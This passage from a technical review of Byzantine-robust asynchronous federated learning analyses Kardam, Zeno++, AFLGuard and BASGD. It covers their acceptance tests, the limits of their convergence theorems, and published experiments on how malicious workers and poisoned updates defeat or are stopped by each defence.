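Even a perfect implementation would have a deeper problem, which the one-dimensional example from the first section shows. Workers A, B and C all read x = 1 and sent +1, and C's late gradient pushed the model away from the minimum. Suppose the server had been running Kardam without dampening. For this loss, every honest worker's coefficient is exactly 1, so the cutoff is 1.

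When C reports, the last accepted gradient is B's +1 and the model has just moved from 0.4 to −0.2. C's gradient is identical to B's, so its tested coefficient is 0/0.6 = 0, the best possible score. The server accepts it and the loss rises sixteenfold. If another honest worker had instead just read x = −0.2 and sent the correct gradient, −0.2, its coefficient would be 1.2/0.6 = 2 and the server would reject the gradient. The filter favours gradients close to the last accepted one, which here was out of date.

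An attacker can get the same perfect score at any time by copying the last accepted gradient. It can work out that gradient without spying on anyone if it downloads the model before and after a step and knows the learning rate. The frequency filter limits how often attackers can do this but still lets three of them repeat an honest worker's step three times, which can move the model well past the point where that step was useful.

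Comparing each worker only with its own past would avoid rejecting the fresh gradient in this example, but it would miss any attacker with a steady bias. The attacker in the previous section acted as if the loss were (x − 5)²/2 and always sent x − 5. When the server subtracts one of the attacker's gradients from another, the 5 cancels and the coefficient is 1, the same as an honest worker's. Label flipping can evade the check in a similar way, because it produces the gradients of a different loss, which can be as smooth as the real one.

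Kardam's comparison with the last accepted gradient does catch the first of these attackers. If an honest +1 has just moved the model from 1 to 0.9, the attacker sends −4.1 and scores 5.1/0.1 = 51. This comparison across workers helps against a sudden change of direction, but it is also the part of the test that penalises honest workers when their gradients are noisy or differ from each other.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) found a related weakness when workers use a Lipschitz test to check the models they download from servers, some of which may be malicious. A malicious server can pass the test with a carefully built model that is arbitrarily far from the correct ones. The paper's system, LiuBei, therefore adds a second filter that limits how far the model can move between successive iterations.

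## Can a small clean dataset on the server separate delay from malice?

With a small clean dataset, the server can estimate whether an update would improve the model, but not whether a harmful update is malicious or merely late. Zeno++, a method by Xie and colleagues, therefore applies updates that seem to lower the loss on the server's data and discards the rest, regardless of who sent them or how old they are.

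### Scoring an update by how much it helps

The idea comes from Zeno, an earlier method that Xie and colleagues designed for synchronous training. For each update g, the server computes a descent score at the current model x:

score = (loss at x) − (loss at x − γg) − ρ‖g‖²

The server measures both losses on a random sample of its clean data. Their difference estimates how much the loss would fall if the server applied the update with learning rate γ. The last term penalizes the update's length, ‖g‖, because a short update does less harm if it is bad. The constant ρ sets the size of the penalty.

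Zeno ranks all the updates in a round and averages those with the highest scores. An asynchronous server handles updates one at a time and can't rank them, so the asynchronous version, Zeno+, accepts any update that scores at least a fixed threshold, −γε. The small number ε lets through some updates that look slightly harmful. Before scoring an update, Zeno+ rescales it to the length of the server update v, which is the gradient on the clean data.

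In the first section's example, the model was at x = −0.2 when C's late update of +1 arrived, and the learning rate was 0.6. If the clean data are perfectly representative, v is −0.2 and the server shrinks C's update to +0.2. Applying it would move the model to −0.32 and raise the loss from 0.02 to 0.051. A fresh honest update of −0.2 would lower the loss to 0.003. With ρ and ε close to zero, the server rejects C's update and accepts the fresh one, whereas Kardam did the opposite.

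Zeno+ has to evaluate the loss for every arriving update, which Xie and colleagues considered too slow even to test. Zeno++ replaces the fall in loss with an estimate that holds for small steps:

(loss at x) − (loss at x − γg) ≈ γ⟨v, g⟩

Here ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product: multiply the two gradients parameter by parameter and add up the results. The score becomes

γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖²

The server can use the same v for many updates. It recomputes v in the background, either when it is idle or after every k changes to the model. In the main experiments, k was 10 and each v came from 128 images, so the server processed an average of 12.8 images per change, a tenth of what a worker processes for one gradient. The drawback is that v itself becomes slightly stale between recomputations.

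### The test as an angle

After rescaling, g and v have the same length, so ⟨v, g⟩ equals ‖v‖² cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Dividing the acceptance test by γ‖v‖² gives

accept if cos θ ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

For image classification, Xie and colleagues used γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1, which makes the cutoff 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖².

| Squared length of v | Lowest cosine accepted | Widest angle accepted |
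|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.015 | 89° |
| 5 | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | −0.08 | 95° |
| 0.2 | −0.48 | 119° |
| Below 0.098 | −1 | 180° |

An update never has to agree much with v to pass the test. Near a minimum, v is short, and once ‖v‖² falls below about 0.098, an update in any direction passes, including one exactly opposite to v.

A small change in the cutoff can greatly change how much random noise the server accepts. In a model with a million parameters, the cosine between v and a random vector typically has a magnitude of about 0.001, so the server would reject almost all random noise when ‖v‖² is 20 and accept almost all of it when ‖v‖² is 1.

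An attacker can find out which cutoff applies. Every accepted update moves the model by exactly γ‖v‖, so anyone who knows the learning rate and downloads the model before and after a step can calculate ‖v‖. Setting ε to zero would remove this weakness by fixing the cutoff at 0.02 regardless of ‖v‖, but the server would then reject more of the noisy honest gradients near a minimum. Xie and colleagues found that ε made little difference to training speed, but they tested this with sign flipping, which does not wait for v to become short.

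### How far rescaling limits the harm

Rescaling removes the attacker's control over the size of an update, so multiplying a gradient by −10 has the same effect as multiplying it by −1. The steps are also shortest where the test is weakest. At ‖v‖² = 0.098, a step in exactly the wrong direction has a length of 0.03 and raises the loss by about 0.01. Such steps make v longer, so the server soon starts rejecting them.

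The attacker can then move sideways. Suppose the model has two parameters and the loss is (x² + y²)/2, so ‖v‖² is the squared distance s from the minimum. Suppose also that the server recomputes v after every step. If the attacker always sends the most harmful direction that passes, each update changes s to

1.006·s + 0.02

By Pythagoras, a sideways step of length 0.1‖v‖ adds 0.01·s to the squared distance s. The agreement the test requires subtracts only 0.004·s, and the allowance for ε adds 0.02, so the model moves further away with every accepted update. Starting from s = 0.098, the attacker needs 149 updates to raise s to 5 and 321 to raise it to 20, if no honest updates arrive in between.

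The cause is the small-step estimate, which ignores the curvature of the loss. Zeno+ computes the actual fall in loss, and with the same settings it would stop this attacker at s = 5. Zeno++ contains the attacker only if ρ is greater than Lγ²/2, where L is the Lipschitz coefficient. That threshold is 0.005 in this example, more than twice the ρ that Xie and colleagues used.

Honest updates make the attack much harder. One fresh honest gradient multiplies s by 0.81, so the attacker needs about 35 updates per honest one to keep driving the model away. If eight of ten equally fast workers are malicious, for example, they send only four updates per honest one, and s would settle between about 0.38 and 0.47. Flooding still works against this test, but it takes far more updates than against an undefended server.

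### What the convergence theorem guarantees

For losses with many minima, such as those of neural networks, Xie and colleagues prove that after T accepted updates

average squared gradient ≤ (starting loss − lowest loss)/(α√γ·T) + (√γ/α) × O(k²V₁ + V₃ + ε)

V₁ is the largest squared length a gradient can have, and V₃ bounds the average squared difference between the gradient on the clean data and the true gradient. O(…) means at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The number α can be any positive number for which

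ρ ≥ α√γ·V₁/V₂

where V₂ is the smallest squared length v can have. The first term of the bound shrinks as training continues. The second seems to vanish as the learning rate falls, and Xie and colleagues conclude that with γ = 1/(LT) the whole bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

The condition on ρ undermines this conclusion. It makes ρ/γ, the main part of the cutoff, at least (α/√γ)·V₁/V₂, which grows without limit as the learning rate γ shrinks, while a cosine cannot exceed 1. With α = 0.1, V₁ = V₂ and ε = 0, an update has to point exactly along v to pass at a learning rate of 0.01. At 0.0001 the required cosine is at least 10, so the server rejects every update and T stays at zero. With a positive ε, the same thing happens at a smaller learning rate.

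The server can keep accepting updates only if α is at most √γ·(V₂ + ε)/V₁, so α must shrink along with √γ. The factor √γ/α is then at least V₁/(V₂ + ε) however small γ becomes, and the second term does not vanish. In the proof, the expression in brackets includes V₁/2, so if V₂ is at most half of V₁, the second term is at least V₁, which the squared gradient cannot exceed anyway. With the settings from the image experiments, the second term is at least 25 times V₁.

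Xie and colleagues worded the theorem more cautiously in the version they published in 2020. The preprint stated that the algorithm "converges to a critical point", while the published theorem states only that it has this error bound.

Zeno++ may still perform better than its theorem guarantees. Suppose v is always the exact current gradient and ρ = cγ for some fixed c. Summing the changes in loss shows that, for a small learning rate, the average squared gradient norm is eventually at most about ε/c. This bound is 5 when c = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, and zero when ε = 0.

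Real server updates are noisy, however. Harm from an attacker who knows the error in v can be ruled out only if that error is smaller than c times the length of v, which here means 2% of the length. A sample of 128 images is unlikely to give an error that small, so it matters that attackers don't know the sample when they choose their updates. Zeno ensures this by drawing its sample after the updates have arrived. Zeno++ gives up this precaution when it reuses an existing v.

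### Half of the honest updates rejected

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ and Kardam in the same CIFAR-10 experiments, with ten workers and sign-flipping attackers. They took the server's 2,500 images at random from the training set and divided the rest among the workers. They ran each experiment for 200 epochs and repeated it ten times.

| Attackers | Longest delay | Honest gradients rejected |
|---|---|---|
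| 0 | 5 | 47.4% |
| 0 | 10 | 49.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 47.9% |
| 4 | 15 | 56.7% |
| 8 | 5 | 52.7% |
| 8 | 15 | 60.5% |

These losses are heavy, though smaller than Kardam's. With four attackers, Zeno++ trained only slightly more slowly than undefended training without an attack. With eight, it was even slower but kept improving, while undefended training failed. If all workers reported equally often, only about eight of every 100 arriving gradients in the last row were both honest and accepted.

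The cutoff in these runs was never above 0.02, so nearly half of the honest gradients must have been almost perpendicular to the server update or pointed against it, even without an attack. Delay may explain some of this, but the rejection rate rose by only two percentage points when the longest delay doubled from 5 to 10. Noise from small batches is probably the larger cause.

High rejection rates for honest gradients also affect how well the test catches sign flipping. After rescaling, a reversed gradient has the same cosine as the honest one but with the opposite sign. If the cutoff is zero, the server accepts the reversed gradient whenever it would have rejected the honest one, so a server that rejects 48% of honest gradients would accept 48% of reversed ones. The test does better than this when ‖v‖² is above 5 and worse when it is below. Xie and colleagues report that Zeno++ removed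 most of the harmful gradients but do not give the share. Some accepted reversed gradients may even have helped, since any gradient accepted with a cutoff of zero or more points downhill on the clean data.

On the language dataset WikiText-2, Zeno++ rejected 10.1% of honest gradients, whether there were zero, four or six attackers. The shorter delays and smaller number of attackers, which Xie and colleagues mention, can't be the main reason the rate was so low, because Zeno++ rejected 49.4% on CIFAR-10 with the same maximum delay and no attackers. The WikiText-2 experiment also used different settings (γ = 20, ρ = 10 and ε = 2), under which a gradient pointing in any direction passes once ‖v‖² falls below 1.33. Without the lengths of v, it is unclear whether the honest gradients agreed better with the server update or the acceptance check was more lenient.

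### Does the server need the workers at all?

A server with clean data could ignore the workers and train on that data alone. Malicious workers could then do no harm, so a defence is worthwhile only if it produces a better model than training on the clean data alone.

In the published comparisons, Zeno++ does better than training on the server's clean data alone. Xie and colleagues trained a model on only the server's 2,500 images, using the best learning rate they could find, and it did badly on both the training and the test images. Zeno++ did much better, even with eight attackers. In a test by Fang and colleagues on handwritten digits, a model trained only on the server's 100 trusted images had an error rate of 21%. With Zeno++, the error rate was 8% without an attack and 9–10% under attack. Fang and colleagues used a simplified Zeno++ that accepts any update with a positive cosine, which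 is equivalent to setting both ρ and ε to zero.

Newer tests by Gao and colleagues are less favourable. With 100 clean images and a fifth of the clients malicious, the error rate of Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 rose from 23% to 32–34% under five untargeted attacks. Backdoors worked on 37–54% of images with the trigger. The server's clean images contain no triggers, so an update can lower the loss on them and still plant a backdoor. Fang and colleagues had measured a backdoor success rate of only 6% on the same dataset, but with a much lower learning rate and a less accurate model.

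In a regression task with driving data, the error with Zeno++ grew without limit under three of four attacks, while undefended training stayed stable under the same three. Gao and colleagues do not explain this failure. Rescaling could be the cause, because it ties the size of every step to the length of v. If v grows as the model gets worse, as in the two-parameter example, the steps grow too.

### Why clean data can outweigh a majority

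As the flooding proof showed, a server without clean data cannot tell whether workers that steer the model to x = 5 are honest or attackers leading it away from 0. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) describes two ways to handle this ambiguity when half or more of the data cannot be trusted. In list-decodable learning, the server returns several possible answers. In the semi-verified approach, it uses a small amount of trusted data to pick one of them. Here, even a rough measurement from trusted data is enough to distinguish 0 from 5.

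*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) supports this with experiments on data from many sources. Its method learned successfully with a relatively small clean dataset, even when more than half of the data were corrupted.

Zeno++ uses its clean data to judge thousands of small steps, many of them nearly perpendicular to v, the gradient computed on that data. This is harder than choosing once between answers that are far apart. Zeno++ can tolerate a malicious majority because it judges each update independently of the other workers. However, *FedGuard* (2025) reports that defences based on trusted data become much less effective when a high share of clients is malicious or when clients' data differ strongly.

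### Where the clean data would come from

A company training in its own data centre may already have clean data. Developers routinely set aside part of a dataset for validation, and Xie and colleagues point out that the server can use this part. This works if the company assembled the dataset itself and fears only faulty or hacked machines. If the examples were poisoned before the split, the validation part would be poisoned too.

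A clean dataset is harder to get in federated learning because the data are on users' devices. Fang and colleagues think collecting a small one is still feasible. For example, Google could collect typing data from its own employees for Gboard, its phone keyboard, which learns to predict the next word. They acknowledge that their own defence, which also relies on a small trusted dataset, may fail if someone poisons that dataset.

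Cox, Chen and colleagues share Yang and Li's privacy objection to keeping data on the server (*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, 2024). The objection is strongest if the data come from users. Using data volunteered by employees avoids most of the problem, but employees may not type like the public, and a server update computed from unusual data can point away from honest clients' updates. A defence's acceptance test determines how much of this mismatch the defence can tolerate.

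Opinions have also shifted among researchers who build these defences. Minghong Fang co-wrote both the 2022 paper that called trusted data affordable and the 2026 paper by Gao and colleagues, which says the assumption "rarely holds in practice". The experiments do not settle whether a server can realistically obtain such data, because they avoid the difficulty of collecting it. Xie and colleagues set aside a random part of the training set, and Gao and colleagues sampled the server's examples from the clients' data, which a real federated server cannot see.

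Other researchers accept the need for clean data and try to use it for more than filtering. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) uses the server's dataset both to filter updates and to train the model directly. It combines the remaining updates with a geometric median, a robust average that treats each update as a single point. Zeno++ uses its clean data only to check other machines' updates, so the model learns nothing from a step in which the update is rejected.

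## Does limiting the distance from the server's own update work better?

Limiting the distance works better than Zeno++'s test when the server's clean data are unrepresentative. With representative data, the evidence is mixed. The defence that works this way is AFLGuard, by Fang and colleagues. Its server computes an update v from a small trusted dataset, as in Zeno++, and accepts a worker's update g only if

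‖g − v‖ ≤ λ‖v‖

The number λ sets the maximum distance between g and v, as a multiple of v's length. If g is farther away than that, the server leaves the model unchanged.

### A ball instead of a cone

Zeno++ mainly checks whether a client's update g points within about 90 degrees of the server's own update v, and then rescales g to the length of v. Drawn as arrows from a common starting point, the updates Zeno++ accepts fill a very wide cone around v, while those AFLGuard accepts end inside a ball around the tip of v. With AFLGuard, the server applies accepted updates at their original length.

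The table gives the limits for four values of λ, with lengths as multiples of v's length.

| λ | Widest angle accepted | Longest update along v | Longest at right angles to v | Longest opposite to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30° | 1.5 | None | None |
| 1 | Just under 90° | 2 | None | None |
| 1.5 | 180° | 2.5 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 180° | 2.8 | 1.50 | 0.8 |

A λ below 1 limits both the angle and the length of an accepted update. When λ is above 1, the ball contains the starting point, so an update in any direction passes if it is short enough. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for three of their six datasets and 1.8 for the other three.

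In the first section's example, C's late update of +1 arrived when the model was at x = −0.2. With perfect clean data, v is −0.2, so the distance is 1.2. At λ = 1.5 the limit is 0.3, and the server rejects the update. One step earlier, B's stale +1 arrived at x = 0.4, where v is +0.4. The distance and the limit are both 0.6, so the update just passes. It lowered the loss, but at λ = 1 the server would have rejected it too.

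### What an attacker can send

At λ = 1.5, an attacker can send −0.5v, which points in exactly the wrong direction. Suppose every honest update equals v and a share p of the accepted updates are −0.5v. The average update is then

(1 − p)v − 0.5pv = (1 − 1.5p)v

If 20% of the updates are malicious, the average is 0.7v, so training slows by 30%. If more than two thirds are malicious, the average changes sign and training moves away from the minimum. For any λ above 1, the sign changes when the malicious share is 1/λ, which is 56% at λ = 1.8. For λ below 1, the sign never changes, because even the worst accepted update, (1 − λ)v, points in the same direction as v.

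In practice, honest updates differ from v, and the server rejects some of them. If it rejected half of the honest updates in this example but accepted every malicious one, attackers would need to send only half of all updates to stop progress at λ = 1.5.

### What the theorem guarantees

Fang and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the trained model and the best one, and state that it holds for any number of malicious clients. They assume that the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount μ. They also assume that the clients' data and the trusted data all come from the same distribution, and that the server computes v on the current model. After t updates,

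distance from best model ≤ (1 − q)^t × (starting distance) + 4γA(λ + 1)/q

where

q = 1 − √(1 − 2γμL/(μ + L)) − γLλ − 8γB(λ + 1)

Here γ is the learning rate and L is the Lipschitz coefficient. A and B reflect the error from using a small sample of trusted data. The clients' delays do not appear, because the test limits what an accepted update can do regardless of its age.

The bound shrinks only if q is positive, a condition the theorem does not spell out. Suppose the trusted data are perfect, so B is zero. Since 1 − √(1 − z) is never more than z, q can be positive only if

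λ < 2μ/(μ + L)

The right-hand side is at most 1, because μ cannot exceed L. The theorem also caps the learning rate at 2/(μ + L), which tightens the condition to λ < μ/L. With small learning rates, λ must be below about μ/(μ + L), which is at most one half. The experiments used λ values of 1.5 and 1.8, so the theorem covers none of them.

Fang and colleagues built one of the six datasets, a synthetic regression problem, to satisfy their assumptions, with μ = L = 1. At their settings (γ = 1/1600 and λ = 1.5), the first term of the bound grows about 3.5-fold over the 2,000 updates, even with perfect trusted data. No proof could show that the claim holds at this λ regardless of the number of attackers, because the model would keep moving away from the minimum if all the accepted updates were −0.5v.

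The sampling error is an even larger obstacle. B grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of model parameters to trusted examples, so the trusted dataset has to grow with the number of parameters to keep q positive, although Fang and colleagues remark that it does not. With the regression model's 100 parameters and the server's 100 trusted examples, the paper's formulas put 8B above 50, when it has to be below 1. Even with λ close to zero and the best possible learning rate, the server would need more than half a million trusted examples, while the whole training set had 8,000.

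The proof also treats every arriving update as accepted. As with Zeno++, t has to count accepted updates only.

If λ is below 1 and v is the exact gradient, every accepted update points less than 90 degrees away from v, so a small enough step lowers the loss whoever sent the update. This argument doesn't require convexity. A small enough step also lowers the loss when v is inexact, provided its error is less than √(1 − λ²) times v's length. At λ = 0.5, this limit is 87% of v's length, compared with 2% for Zeno++ at the settings in the previous section.

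### Why a strict limit shuts out honest workers

A strict test often rejects honest workers' updates. When Fang and colleagues set λ to 0.5 on MNIST, the server rejected so many that the error was high.

Minibatch noise is enough to cause this. Let the true gradient have length 1, and let a and b be the lengths of the random errors in the worker's gradient and in v. In a large model, independent random errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the true gradient, so by Pythagoras

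‖g − v‖² ≈ a² + b²

‖v‖² ≈ 1 + b²

At λ = 1, an honest update passes only if a is at most 1, meaning that the noise is no longer than the true gradient. Near a minimum the true gradient becomes very short while the noise remains, so honest updates start to fail. Once almost nothing but noise is left, they pass only if

λ ≥ √(1 + trusted examples / examples per minibatch)

For CIFAR-10, with 100 trusted images and 64 per minibatch, the right-hand side is 1.6. This rough calculation assumes everyone draws from the same data, but it suggests why a λ of 1.8 worked there. With λ below 1, the server would stop accepting honest updates well before training finishes, but with λ at 1.8 it also accepts −0.8v.

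Setting λ too high also fails. At λ = 5, gradient deviation and the adaptive attack both caused high error on MNIST. Fang and colleagues chose λ using 200 clean examples drawn to match the clients' combined data. The defence itself uses another 100, so their server benefited from 300 clean examples in total.

### The comparison of five methods

Besides the regression problem, the datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, microscope images of colorectal tissue, and movement data from the smartphones of 30 people. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious, delays ranged from 0 to 10, and the server recomputed v after every ten updates. For the five real datasets, half of the trusted examples came from a single class.

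The table shows test error on CIFAR-10. BASGD is the buffered method of Yang and Li.

| Method | No attack | Gradient deviation | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous SGD, no defence | 26% | 90% | 90% |
| Kardam | 29% | 90% | 90% |
| BASGD | 47% | 90% | 90% |
| Zeno++ | 41% | 60% | 82% |
| AFLGuard | 26% | 30% | 36% |

AFLGuard did not increase the error when nobody attacked, and it was the only method that kept the error below 40% under both attacks. Fang and colleagues tested a simplified Kardam as well as the simplified Zeno++ described earlier. Their Kardam used only the Lipschitz filter, with the median coefficient as the cutoff.

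On the tissue images, the adaptive attack raised AFLGuard's error from 22% to 33%. On the other four datasets, no attack raised it by more than four percentage points, and backdoors worked on at most 4% of inputs with the trigger in any dataset. With 45% malicious clients on MNIST, the error stayed close to that of undefended training without an attack. This fits the earlier calculation that, at λ = 1.5, attackers with a 45% share who always sent −0.5v would cut the average step to about a third but could not reverse it.

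On the regression problem, AFLGuard and Zeno++ both had a squared error of 0.03 in every test, so the errors don't show that AFLGuard works better, although the parameters Zeno++ learned were somewhat further from the true ones.

### How much does delay matter?

AFLGuard's error on MNIST barely changed when Fang and colleagues raised the maximum client delay from 5 to 50. By contrast, Kardam's error under Gaussian noise rose from 14% to 39% when the maximum went from 5 to 10. A synchronous version of AFLGuard, which has no stale updates, had an error of 5% under three of the attacks, compared with 7% for the asynchronous version.

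The low learning rate may explain this. It was 1/3200 for MNIST, so 50 updates move the model by at most 1.6% of the length of a typical gradient. A gradient 50 updates old should still be close to a fresh one, unless the loss curves very sharply. Gao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, which is 32 times higher, and report that AFLGuard got notably worse on Fashion-MNIST as client delays grew.

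The server's own update, v, can be stale too. In Fang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, AFLGuard's error stayed close to normal when the server reused v for up to 200 updates, but Zeno++ withstood the adaptive attack only up to 80 updates. Reusing v saves the server a lot of computation, but the theorem does not cover it.

### When the clean data are unrepresentative

AFLGuard's clearest advantage over Zeno++ is that it tolerates skewed trusted data. Fang and colleagues varied the share of trusted images that came from one class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a share of 10% means the trusted data are balanced.

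| Share from one class | Zeno++, no attack | AFLGuard, no attack | Zeno++, adaptive attack | AFLGuard, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 24% | 77% | 32% |
| 50% | 41% | 26% | 82% | 36% |
| 60% | 54% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| 80% | 68% | 31% | 90% | 36% |
| 100% | 90% | 31% | 90% | 39% |

In the last row, the server's trusted images all show one kind of object, yet AFLGuard trains a usable model. Fang and colleagues say Zeno++ fails because it requires updates to point in roughly the same direction as v. If all the trusted images show aeroplanes, v always pushes the model to answer "aeroplane", and the server rejects any update that pushes the other way.

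AFLGuard probably still works because λ is above 1. At 1.8, the server accepts an update directly opposed to v if it is less than 0.8 times as long as v. As the model learns about other objects and gets worse at aeroplanes, v gets longer, so the server accepts updates farther from v, including more of the honest ones. A λ above 1 also lets through attackers' updates that point the wrong way.

This tolerance has limits. When all the trusted movement data came from one activity, AFLGuard's error was 12% without an attack but between 36% and 54% under the five attacks. When all the trusted tissue images came from one class, the error rose from 34% to as much as 62%. The server always had some representative data, because the 200 examples used to choose λ matched the clients' data.

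The five-method comparison used a share of 50%, which put Zeno++ at a disadvantage. With balanced trusted data, Zeno++ and AFLGuard were about equal on CIFAR-10 under label flipping (33% and 34%) and Gaussian noise (33% and 32%). Under gradient deviation, the gap shrank from 30 percentage points to 5. AFLGuard was still far better against the adaptive attack and the backdoor. The backdoor worked on 95% of the triggered images with Zeno++ and 1% with AFLGuard.

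### Was the adaptive attack the strongest possible?

The adaptive attack was probably not the strongest possible. Fang and colleagues tailored it to AFLGuard, yet on CIFAR-10 it raised Zeno++'s error by 41 percentage points and AFLGuard's by only 10. AFLGuard could be harder to attack, but the attack came from synchronous training, and they did not test three weaknesses of a server that judges updates one at a time.

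AFLGuard does not limit how often a client can report. With λ = 1.8, the simple calculation puts the turning point at 56% malicious updates. Eight malicious clients out of 40 would reach it by reporting five times as often as the others. In the experiments, the malicious clients had the same random delays as the others.

An attacker can also find the edge of the ball. The server sends the current model back to a client right after judging its update, so two colluding clients that report one after the other can tell whether the second update changed the model. They can try larger and larger versions of a harmful update until the server rejects one. They can fail repeatedly without penalty because AFLGuard keeps no record of rejections.

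The backdoor test was also easy because the malicious clients enlarged their updates, making them more likely to fall outside the ball. An attacker who knows λ could instead shrink a backdoor update until it fits, which is always possible when λ is above 1. Smaller updates have less effect, so the attacker would have to send more of them.

### Later tests of AFLGuard

Kang and Li discussed AFLGuard in 2024 but did not test it. They share the privacy objection to its clean dataset.

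Pang and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the AFLGuard paper, tested the defence in buffered training in 2025. Six older attacks lowered its accuracy by at most 8.1 percentage points, which supports the original results. PoiSAFL did more damage, but AFLGuard still lost the least accuracy of the eight defences in three of the five settings. When the attacker knew which type of defence the server used, AFLGuard's losses rose to between 25 and 49 points, and most of the other defences lost more. The server's trusted data resembled the clients' data, so skew in the trusted data cannot explain the losses.

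The 2026 tests by Gao and colleagues are less favourable to AFLGuard, although one of the researchers had also worked on it. On CIFAR-10, AFLGuard's error was 25% without an attack and 36–39% under five untargeted attacks, a few percentage points worse than Zeno++ in every case. Backdoors worked on 17–32% of triggered images, compared with 1% in the original paper, but this was still better than Zeno++'s result.

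The results varied a lot between datasets. On CIFAR-100, the Min-Max attack raised AFLGuard's error from 43% to 92%, while Zeno++'s error reached 63%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same attack raised AFLGuard's error only from 60% to 62%. Unlike Zeno++, AFLGuard stayed stable on the driving data, but its error under sign flipping was 0.43, higher than the 0.29 of undefended training.

Several differences from the 2022 experiments could explain this. Gao and colleagues drew the trusted examples evenly from all the clients' data, which removes the skew that had hurt Zeno++ most. They also used a higher learning rate and attacks absent from the original paper. One of these, projected gradient descent, keeps a backdoor update within a set length instead of enlarging it, and was one of the two most successful backdoors against AFLGuard on CIFAR-10.

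Gao and colleagues also varied how much the data differed between clients. On Fashion-MNIST, once each class had most of its examples in a single group of clients, the errors of AFLGuard and Zeno++ rose sharply even under simple attacks. An honest client that holds mostly one kind of image sends updates far from v, even if v is a good summary of everyone's data. A server that widens the ball to include this client's updates also accepts malicious updates that are farther from v.

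## Does waiting for several updates restore the protection of robust averaging?

Waiting for several updates restores much of the protection of robust averaging, but only if each worker counts only once in each aggregation and the honest updates still resemble each other. FedBuff waits for K updates but averages them, and a single fast attacker can fill its buffer. Several newer defences replace the average with a more robust aggregation rule, and none requires the server to have a private trusted dataset.

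### BASGD: one vote per buffer

BASGD, which Yang and Li describe in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, has B buffers instead of one:

1. Worker number s always reports to the buffer whose number is the remainder of s divided by B. With 15 workers and five buffers, workers 0, 5 and 10 share buffer 0.
2. Each buffer stores the average of the gradients it has received since the last change to the model.
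3. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server takes the median or trimmed mean of the B averages, changes the model and empties the buffers.

The server sends each worker the newest model as soon as that worker reports, so workers never sit idle. A worker gains little by flooding the server with reports, because they affect only its own buffer.

Suppose the honest workers among those 15 send +1, while workers 0 and 1 send −59. Buffers 0 and 1 each average (1 + 1 − 59)/3 = −19, and the other three average +1. The two attackers outweigh the four honest workers who share their buffers, but the median is still +1, so the model is safe. If worker 2 joins the attack, three buffers average −19 and the median becomes −19. Since f attackers can corrupt up to f buffers, Yang and Li suggest B = 2f + 1 for the median.

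More buffers tolerate more attackers but take longer to fill. The table assumes 15 equally fast workers, and the last column also assumes that each report is equally likely to come from any worker.

| Buffers | Attackers the median survives | Gradients per model update, strict rotation | Gradients per model update, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 11.4 |
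| 15 | 7 | 15 | 49.8 |

The last row works only if every attacker keeps replying. If one stops, its buffer stays empty and training halts. BASGD handles this with a timer. When the model hasn't changed for a set time, the server empties all the buffers and splits the responding workers evenly among them. If all f attackers stop replying, the other n − f workers must fill 2f + 1 buffers, so the timer helps only if n is greater than 3f. This is the same one-third limit as in the impossibility section. For 15 workers, it means at most four attackers and nine buffers.

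### What the guarantee covers

Yang and Li prove that after T model updates

average squared gradient ≤ (terms that shrink as T grows) + A₁

A₁ reflects the error that attackers can cause under the same aggregation rule in synchronous training without delays. In effect, the theorem extends a synchronous guarantee to asynchronous training, and delay only slows convergence. The strength of the guarantee depends on A₁. Yang and Li show that A₁ is at most D², where D is the maximum length of the true gradient, provided the rule's expected error is at most D. But the squared length of the gradient can't exceed D² anyway. A second theorem gives an explicit bound for the median and trimmed mean, with a lasting error that grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. Yang and Li concede that this bound is loose for large models.

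Slow workers also count toward the limit on attackers. The theorem requires the number of Byzantine workers plus the number of workers whose delay exceeds a chosen maximum to be at most f. With five buffers, two attackers and one very late honest worker exceed this limit.

### BASGD under attack

The original tests used 30 workers with evenly divided data. On CIFAR-10, attackers multiplied their gradients by −10, and the server used ten buffers against three attackers and 15 against six. Kardam failed to converge in both cases, while BASGD kept fairly good accuracy. Kardam also diverged under this attack on WikiText-2.

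BASGD with ten buffers took a little longer than plain asynchronous SGD to make the same number of passes over the data, but it updates the model far less often in each pass. Training for 160 epochs took between 1,191 and 1,289 seconds with BASGD and 1,172 seconds with plain asynchronous SGD. With minibatches of 25, one pass over CIFAR-10 produces 2,000 gradients, which means 2,000 model updates for plain asynchronous SGD and at most 200 for BASGD. Without attackers, BASGD was slightly less accurate, and the accuracy gap grew with the number of buffers.

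*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) explains that a robust rule alone is not enough against subtler attacks, because attackers can send small errors that stay within the natural variation of honest gradients and add up over many steps.

For each parameter, LIE attackers send the honest average minus z standard deviations. The formula that Yang and Li used gives z ≈ 0.05 for three attackers out of 30 and 0.21 for six. The small z for three attackers may be why they did little harm to any method.

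The proposed remedy is momentum, in which each worker sends a running average that combines 90% of its previous message with 10% of its new gradient. If the model barely moves and the minibatches are independent, this cuts the random spread of the messages to about 23% of its former size, which gives attackers less variation to exploit. Momentum also makes the messages older, with gradients that are nine reports old on average. With momentum, BASGD did considerably better against six LIE attackers and against the Empire attack, which reverses and enlarges the average. On WikiText-2, BASGD with a trimmed mean and no momentum was slightly worse than Kardam under both attacks.

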